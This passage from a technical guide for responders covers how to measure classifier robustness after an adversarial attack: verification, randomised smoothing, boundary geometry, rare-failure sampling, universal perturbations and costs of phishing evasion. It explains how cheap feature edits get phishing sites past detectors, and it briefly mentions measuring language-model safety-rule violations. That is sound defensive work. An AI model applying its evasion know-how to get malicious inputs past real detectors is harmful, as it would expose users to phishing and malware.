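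A tool may therefore run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that limits the total time for a set of related problems to six hours, or 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets none if it runs out of time. A responder can use such a tool to narrow the interval by testing different sizes. If the tool proves that no counterexample exists at a size of 0.1 but finds one at 0.2, the next size to try is 0.15.

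Computers round their calculations, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may change the label in one program but not in another running the same network. In 2026, the competition fixed the software version used to check counterexamples and put those that failed by no more than 0.0001 in a separate category. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but can't settle such cases for every computer. A responder should test any counterexample on the deployed system and shouldn't attach meaning to the last few digits of a distance.

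A proof also covers only the part of the system the tool analysed. If a service shrinks each photograph before classifying it, a proof about the network gives a distance for the shrunken picture, not for the file a customer uploads.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives provable lower bounds for networks of any size, but for a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an existing classifier, called the base classifier. Like Cao and Gong's region-based classification, their smoothed classifier returns the most common answer among many noisy copies of the input. Each input number receives independent noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the base classifier gives the most common answer with probability p, and p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below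 R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 with probability 0.99. With σ = 0.25, the radius is R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

The proof considers the worst possible base classifier. An attacker's change δ moves the centre of the noise, and Cohen and colleagues show that the probability p falls fastest if the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, the probability after the change is

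Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of 0.25 can reduce the probability from 99% to no less than Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 91%, and a change of 0.5 can reduce it to no less than about 63%. The probability can't fall to 50% until the change reaches 0.58, so the most common answer stays the same up to that point.

No one can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the responder has to estimate it cautiously from samples. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the responder can be 95% confident that p is at least about 0.9997, which gives a radius of 0.86 for σ = 0.25. A million copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about 1.13. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) identifies this need for many samples as a major drawback.

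The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the one that was attacked. A responder might find a change of 0.1 that fools the deployed classifier and also calculate a smoothing radius of 0.58 for the same image. Both results can hold because the deployed classifier processes the image once, without noise. The two classifiers are the same only in special cases, such as a linear model with two classes. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists this difference among its main limitations and advises against the method where the answers must match the original model's.

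Smoothing can still be useful as a repair if the operator deploys the smoothed classifier, though it takes more computing and lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen's team proved that one smoothed classifier was correct for 49% of images under any change below 0.5, but it was right on only 67% of unaltered images. For changes below 3.0, the best classifier was provably correct for 12% of images and right on 44% of unaltered ones.

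### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

These methods all reduce the boundary around an input to a single number. An attacker may be able to cross the boundary in many other places, and a responder who has found one crossing needs to know whether it is a rare exception. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (November 2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured the boundary in many directions at once.

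The researchers used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that altered the label, then for the smallest one at right angles to the first, then for the smallest at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50 directions, ordered by distance to the boundary. Combinations of the first n directions form an n-dimensional subspace of the space of possible images. Within each subspace, they also chose 100 random directions and used binary search to find the boundary along each.

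They compared networks with ordinary training and with adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks after changes of different sizes in the first and tenth directions:

| ℓ2 size of change | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarial, first direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
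| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

A change of size 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each pixel value by about one step on the scale from 0 to 255. In the ordinary network, a change of this size crossed the boundary for almost every image in the first direction and for about 90% of images in the tenth. Adversarial training moved the boundary much further away, but changes of size 2 still fooled the adversarially trained network most of the time.

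The boundary was also close in most of the measured directions that lay between the 50. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as the researchers added dimensions to the subspace, mostly over the first few dimensions. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between two of the directions than along either of them. Networks with a different architecture gave similar results, and the training method affected the results more than architecture or accuracy did.

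These findings count against the idea, which Paiton and colleagues attribute to Szegedy's team, that adversarial examples are isolated points. They don't show that the boundary is close in every direction. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and the search chose the ones with the closest boundary. The researchers also left out random directions in which the boundary lay beyond the valid range of pixel values. In some subspaces, this removed up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. The remaining directions probably make the boundary look closer than it is on average. But all the distances are upper bounds, so a better search might find smaller changes that cross the boundary.

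#### How the boundary bends

The study also measured curvature, which describes how sharply a surface bends. A sphere of radius 2 has a curvature of 1/2 everywhere, while a flat surface has a curvature of 0. In a space with many dimensions, a boundary can bend towards the input in some directions and away from it in others, so each point has many curvature values. The researchers tested their formula on spheres, whose curvature is known, and found that it was accurate but two earlier formulas were not.

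In ordinary networks, the decision boundary near an image curved away from the image on average. It curved more sharply within subspaces of adversarial directions than within random subspaces. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near the images.

However, the boundary can't be completely flat. In a linear classifier with ten classes, an exact search would find at most nine directions at right angles to one another that change the label, because comparing ten scores involves at most nine independent combinations of the input numbers. Paiton's team found 50 such directions for every CIFAR-10 image, even after adversarial training.

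A flatter boundary should make local linear steps more accurate, but responders shouldn't rely on this. Croce's team found that DeepFool and other methods greatly overestimated the distance to the boundary on networks that had also been trained to resist attacks.

#### What one adversarial direction tells the responder

A responder who finds one small change that fools an ordinary network can probably find dozens more of similar size, even after blocking that change or training the model to ignore that direction. The responder can test this by repeating the search at right angles to the known change. If the second, fifth and tenth directions also lead to a nearby boundary, the whole model needs repair.

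The other directions may also produce different wrong labels. The study found that the wrong labels near an image were more varied after adversarial training for eight of the ten classes in one architecture and six of the ten in the other. If an attacker made a classifier label a truck as a ship, a search limited to trucks labelled as ships could miss related attacks.

### When the measure of size is wrong

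A distance is useful only if it reflects the differences that matter, and ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances often don't. In Paiton's experiments, a picture of a ship with an ℓ2 change of 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a picture of a horse with a larger change of 1.2 was still clearly a horse. As Cohen's team points out, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 can mean changing one value by 255 steps or a thousand values by 8 steps each, and these would look very different to a person.

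Some changes to an image are large when measured in pixel values but leave its meaning intact. Adding 0.05 to every pixel of a 100 by 100 greyscale image, on a scale from 0 to 1, has an ℓ2 size of 0.05 × √10,000 = 5. Adding a black decimal point of 2 by 2 pixels to a white area has an ℓ2 size of only √4 = 2, but on a cheque it could change the amount. The ℓ∞ measure gives 0.05 for the brightening and 1 for the decimal point, which seems more sensible. But moving black text on a white page by one pixel also has an ℓ∞ size of 1, even though the text reads the same.

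For such changes, the responder can use a more natural measure, such as the angle of a rotation or the number of pixels an image moves. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team mentions earlier work that looked for the smallest geometric transformation that fools a classifier. This search is much easier because it involves only a few numbers. Testing every tenth of a degree between −30° and 30° takes 601 runs of the model. If the smallest tested rotation that changes the label is 4.2°, the smallest rotation that fools the model is at most 4.2°. It could be smaller, because an angle between two tested ones might also cause an error.

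Programs and web pages pose a different problem because they can't vary continuously. There is no program halfway between two others, so a binary search along a line is impossible. A linear step might require changing an instruction by 0.3, which can't be done, and changing a single byte may break the program. The number of altered bytes is only a rough measure of distance, as in the Gmail tests. Counting altered pixels is no better for web pages, because removing a logo changes many pixels but the page may still deceive its victims.

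*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) defines robustness using a measure of change chosen for the task. For a program or a web page, a responder could list the edits that leave it working and count how many it takes to change the classifier's label. This count can sometimes be exact. Suppose there are 50 possible edits, each either made or not. There are 20,875 ways to make one, two or three of them, and at 10 milliseconds each, the responder can test them all in about three and a half minutes. If none changes the label, the distance is at least four edits.

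Testing larger numbers of edits soon becomes impractical. There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten edits from 50, and testing them all would take more than three years. The result also depends on the list, since an attacker who thinks of a 51st edit may need only that one.

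## Estimating how much of the input space an attack covers

The distance to the boundary measures how small a change can fool a classifier, but not how many different changes work. Suppose two altered images each needed a change of 0.3. The first may stop working when someone compresses the file. The second is a much bigger problem if it survives compression and cropping, and its pattern also fools the classifier on thousands of other pictures.

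The attack region is the set of inputs around or related to a known attack that the classifier also gets wrong. No one can map it completely because it can have thousands of dimensions, so a responder has to ask narrower questions:

- How much can this input vary and still fool the classifier?
- On which other inputs does the same change work?
- Which past inputs may belong to the region?

The answer to one says little about the others. A sticker may work in any light but only on one type of sign.

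A figure such as "the attack works in 30% of variations" is meaningless unless the responder also states which variations they tried and how often each occurs. For example, *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) tested two time-series anomaly detection networks with several kinds of random noise. When the noise was about equally strong relative to the signal, both networks withstood uniform noise much better than the other kinds, and Poisson noise caused the most trouble.

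Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed calling a network robust if it withstands variation with at least a stated probability when inputs are drawn from a stated distribution. They argued that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary failures, but a responder investigating an attack can't make it.

### Plain random sampling

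Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, provide a useful starting point. Their measure has two ingredients. One is a distribution p(x) of variations, such as every change of up to 0.1 per pixel with equal probability. The other is a score s(x), the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The classifier makes an error when s(x) is zero or more, so the failure probability is

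P = probability that s(x) ≥ 0 when x is drawn from p(x)

The simplest way to estimate P is to draw random variations, run the classifier on each and count the errors. If it misclassifies 300 of 1,000 variations, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 33%.

Finding no errors also gives an upper bound on P. If P were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A responder who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that P is below about 0.1%. In general, n independent trials without an error give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

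Measuring a small probability takes far more trials than bounding it. With n trials, the estimate of a probability P has a relative error of about 1/√(nP). Reducing that to 10% requires observing about 100 classifier errors, which takes about 100/P trials. If P is one in a million, that is 100 million trials, or about 28 hours at a millisecond each.

### Reaching rare errors in stages

Subset simulation, also called multi-level splitting, replaces one rare event with a series of fairly common ones:

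1. Draw 1,000 random variations and compute s(x) for each. Probably none causes an error, so all the scores are negative.
2. Keep the 100 variations with the highest scores. If the lowest of these scores is −8, about 10% of all variations score −8 or more.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy in small random steps, and reject any step that takes its score below −8 or leaves the permitted range.
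4. Keep the best 100 of the new group, which sets a higher threshold, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

If this takes six stages, 6,000 samples give an estimated failure probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With independent samples, the relative error would be about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million trials to reach the same error.

But the samples aren't independent, because each group descends from the 100 survivors of the last. If the copies hardly move, 1,000 samples carry little more information than 100, and the relative error rises to about 73%. The method can also miss part of the region. Suppose errors occur in two pockets of equal size, but only one is surrounded by high scores. The survivors gather near that pocket, and the estimate is about half the true value. Repeating the procedure may not reveal the mistake, because every run may move towards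 the same pocket.

Taking more steps between stages makes the samples less alike, but each step requires another run of the model. In their main experiment, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps per sample. With those settings, estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 50 million runs, half as many as plain sampling. The advantage is much greater for rarer events, and estimating a probability of one in a trillion takes about 110 million runs instead of 100 trillion.

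That experiment used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had defined 500 properties that the network should have and had proved which ones it could violate. Webb's team found violations of all 172 properties that could be violated and of none of the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest violations, even with 10 billion samples. A typical staged run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

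The team also tested larger image classifiers, including one with about 2 million parameters. The staged estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to work. The estimates needed more steps for CIFAR-10 images than for MNIST digits, which have about a quarter as many input values. A responder can check for correlated samples by doubling the number of steps. A large change in the estimate suggests that it is unreliable.

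The team also trained a digit classifier further to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its probability of failure under random changes of up to 0.2 fell, but for changes of up to 0.3 the probability began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. A responder testing a repair should therefore compare the old and new models at several sizes of change.

### SCARCE

Subset simulation works only if the score rises as an input gets closer to failure. Engineers usually design this score by hand, which is difficult when failures are scattered or have a complicated shape. In *SCARCE* (June 2026), Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed learning the score from examples. An encoder network converts each input to a short list of numbers, and a formula called a ruler measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures. The rest of the method is ordinary subset simulation.

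They tested it on 100 images of handwritten digits. A million random changes to each image gave a reference average failure probability of 0.403%. The five best rulers gave average estimates of 0.402% to 0.403%, while conventional subset simulation gave 0.964%, more than twice the reference.

SCARCE needed between 661,000 and 715,000 queries per image, not much fewer than the million used for the reference. A failure probability of 0.4% also isn't very low, and by the 100/P rule, plain sampling could measure it to within 10% using about 25,000 trials. The experiment is good evidence that the learned score is accurate on digits, but not that it saves queries on very rare errors.

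The method has three other drawbacks for a responder. It needs labelled failures to build the ruler, and an investigation may begin with only one. The best ruler also varies between tasks. When Wang and colleagues estimated how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules, one of the five best rulers for digits had an average error of 57%, while a different ruler had an error of 2.6%. Finally, SCARCE's mathematical guarantee limits only how far the estimate can be too high. Under the method's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the estimate is no more than 20 times the true probability. It could still be far too low, which is usually the more dangerous mistake when a responder is trying to find out how widely an attack works.

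### Measuring the amount of boundary

The boundary-volume method, which Burfitt and colleagues published in March 2026, measures how much decision boundary passes through a chosen part of the input space. The responder samples random points there and uses the fast gradient sign method to check whether the label changes within a small distance ε of each point. The share of points where the label changes is an estimate of the volume of a thin layer around the boundary.

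For small ε, the layer of points within ε of the boundary has a volume of about 2ε times the boundary's area. In two dimensions, a straight boundary of length 1 across a unit square has a layer of area 0.02 when ε is 0.01. If 6% of random points in the square lie within 0.01 of the boundary, the boundary's total length is about 3, so it must bend or consist of several pieces.

Burfitt's team took 100,000 samples from each of three parts of the input space: all possible images, the areas around training images, and the areas around boundary points between training images of different classes. With that many samples, an estimated share is extremely unlikely to be off by 0.01 or more, however many dimensions the input has. But if the true share is one in a million, an error of 0.01 is 10,000 times that share. The result is also a lower bound, because the fast gradient sign method can miss a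 nearby boundary.

The researchers didn't test the method on attacks because they wanted to understand why some networks classify new images better than others. They used small networks and left out most of the results for all possible images because these were too noisy. For networks designed for images, the settings that gave the best accuracy also tended to give the least, or nearly the least, boundary around the training images.

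A responder could adapt the method by sampling around the attacked inputs before and after a repair. But the amount of boundary doesn't measure the size of the attack region. A field 10 metres square needs 40 metres of fence, while a hundred separate plots, each one metre square, have the same total area but need 400 metres. A repair could therefore reduce the amount of boundary without shrinking the attack region, by merging small pockets of errors into one large one.

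### Why a tiny region can be easy to reach

A low failure rate under random changes doesn't show that a classifier is safe from attack. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, an attacker reached the boundary by moving each of the 10,000 input numbers by 0.01. Suppose a tester instead changes each number at random by up to 0.05, five times as much. The random changes nearly cancel, so the probability of crossing the boundary is less than one in 10²⁶⁰. In one experiment, Webb's team treated any probability below about one in 10¹⁰⁸ as zero. With that setting, their method would report no failures for this classifier, even though the attacker can fool it with much smaller changes.

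Webb and colleagues acknowledge that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are. They add that the errors may have a probability of exactly zero under the assumed distribution.

Volume also doesn't measure shape. Stalder and colleagues define the adversarial volume of an image as the volume of all points within a set distance of it that the classifier gets wrong and a person would get right. The same volume could form a ball at the edge of the permitted range, or a thin strand that runs almost up to the image, which an attacker could reach with a much smaller change.

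In many dimensions, random sampling also rarely produces small changes. If a tester randomly changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.05, only about one sample in 26 trillion will have an ℓ∞ size below 0.0495, because at least one value is almost certain to change by nearly the full 0.05. A test at one budget therefore measures errors only for changes of almost exactly that size.

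Experiments on trained networks also show that a model can resist random changes and still be vulnerable to designed ones. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models trained by 13 methods. Adversarial training usually improved resistance to both kinds of change but somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs. Training aimed at random changes kept more of that accuracy but protected less against designed changes.

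Random sampling is more useful around the attacker's input than around the original. If 95% of small random changes to the attacker's input leave the wrong answer unchanged, the attack will probably survive compression, and other people may be able to reuse it. If only 2% do, the attacker may have to prepare each input carefully and deliver it unaltered.

### The same change on other inputs

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single small change, called a universal perturbation, could alter a classifier's answer on most photographs. An attacker who has one doesn't need to search for a new change for each image. The responder therefore needs to know whether the change they recovered from an image is universal or works only on that image.

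To estimate how much of the input space an attack covers, investigators can add the same change to other images. If they choose 1,000 images at random from those the classifier labels correctly, and the change causes errors on 620, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 65%. They should repeat the test with the same pixel changes in scrambled order. If the scrambled version causes only 20 errors, the attack's effect depends on the pattern of the change and not just its size.

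The responder should also count the errors for each class. An overall rate of 10% could mean that the change works on one in ten images in every class, or on every truck image and no others. If it works only on trucks, blocking or reviewing truck images may be enough until the model is repaired.

The same test works for other kinds of input. For malware, the responder can add the attacker's extra bytes to other malicious files. They must then run each altered file in isolation to check that it still does its damage, since a file that no longer works is not a successful attack, even if the scanner accepts it.

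### Physical conditions

For a sticker or projected pattern, the responder can test variations in viewing conditions on a grid. Light and viewing angle usually vary between approaches, but a car passes through many distances in a single approach, so the responder should record the distances at which the error occurs.

Five levels of light and four angles make 20 combinations. Driving past the sign 15 times in each takes 300 approaches, but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one combination. If the attack never works in 15 approaches, its true success rate could still be as high as 18%. Nor can these tests show for certain how the attack performs at light levels and angles between those tested.

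The overall success rate depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the tests give these results:

| Light | Share of traffic | Approaches where the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 10% |
| Dusk | 15% | 60% |
| Night | 5% | 90% |

The unweighted average of the three success rates is 53%. Weighting them by traffic gives 0.80 × 10% + 0.15 × 60% + 0.05 × 90%, or 21.5%, which is a better estimate of the share of passing cars that a permanent sticker affected. But someone who projects a pattern can wait for night, when it works 90% of the time. The responder should report the rate for each condition as well as the average.

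### Permitted edits with costs

Some of the edits that get a web page past a classifier cost a phisher much less than others, and a simple count of edits ignores this difference. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack region in terms of these costs. It uses a public collection of 11,055 websites, each with 30 features that take one of three values: suspicious, neutral or legitimate.

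Improving a feature by one level has a cost of 1 unit if a phisher can do it within a day, such as changing where the page's links lead, and 4 units if it takes weeks, such as building up a site's traffic. A search tries combinations of improvements in order of increasing cost until the classifier accepts the site, which gives the exact minimum evasion cost. The researchers then calculated the survival rate S(B), the share of correctly detected phishing sites that the classifier still detects under every combination with a total cost of B or less.

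The four classifiers tested had accuracies from 92.7% to 96.5%, and each had a median evasion cost of 2. They still detected only 22% to 28% of sites when the attacker had a budget of 2, and 2% or 3% at a budget of 4. For each classifier, more than 80% of the edits in the lowest-cost evasions were to just three features. For one classifier, these were where links led, the site's security certificate and where its forms sent data.

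This suggests that a responder should look for features that many attacks change with little effort, and either make them harder to fake or stop relying on them. In another test, the researchers kept only eight features, most of them slow to change, and assumed that attackers couldn't make the slowest ones look fully legitimate. Against three of the four classifiers, 17% to 19% of sites then could not evade detection within the maximum budget of 18. For the remaining sites, the median cost was still 2, because the eight features included the certificate, which is easy to change.

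Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of features limits robustness more than the choice of classifier does. Their experiments support this for the four classifiers they tested. Their proof assumes that a single cheap edit can get many sites past each classifier, so it doesn't rule out a better classifier for which this isn't true.

The numbers may also not apply to current phishing. The data set dates from 2015 and lacks newer signals such as a page's visual similarity to a known brand. The search changed lists of features rather than working pages, and allowed only edits that made a feature look more legitimate. Attackers with other options might find cheaper ways to evade detection. A responder would need to list the possible edits and their costs for their own detector, then check that the edited pages still work.

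### Searching old logs

Once the responder knows what belongs to the attack region, they can search past inputs for matches. They might look for images that contain the recovered pattern, files with the same added bytes, or pages with the same combination of easy edits. They then rerun the matches through the model version in service at the time.

The number of matches isn't the number of attacks, because some matches are innocent and the search misses some attacks. The responder can correct for both:

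estimated attacks = matches × precision / recall

Precision is the share of matches that are real attacks, and recall is the share of real attacks that the search finds. Suppose a search of 30 million inputs returns 400 matches. The responder examines a random 100 and confirms 60 as attacks, so the precision is 60%. They also make 100 new variants of the attack, and the search finds 80 of them, so the recall is 80%. The estimated number of attacks among the 30 million inputs is 400 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 300.

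The recall figure is the weakest part of this calculation, because the attacker's variants may differ from the responder's. Wang and colleagues used the same correction in work on language models. When they measured precision and recall on one style of attack and applied them to another, the estimate was 42% too low. Remeasuring both on the new style brought the estimate within 3% of the target.

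An innocent match may still need attention, because a genuine customer's photograph can fall inside the attack region by chance and get the same wrong answer. The responder should leave that photograph out of the attack count but correct the decision.

Incomplete logs usually make the count too low. Many services keep only the inputs they flagged, so a search finds the attacker's failed attempts but misses successful evasions, which the classifier accepted. Compressing inputs before storage can also remove the small change that fooled the classifier, so the classifier may label the stored copy correctly on replay. If the service deletes inputs after 30 days, the earliest match shows only that the attack had begun by then.

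A random sample of accepted inputs can correct for some of this. Suppose the service kept every flagged input and a random 1% of the others, and the responder confirmed five attacks among the flagged inputs and two in the sample. Each sampled attack represents about 100, so the estimate is 5 + 2 × 100 = 205 attacks. With only two sampled attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to 730. If the sample had contained none, there could still have been about 300 attacks among the accepted inputs.
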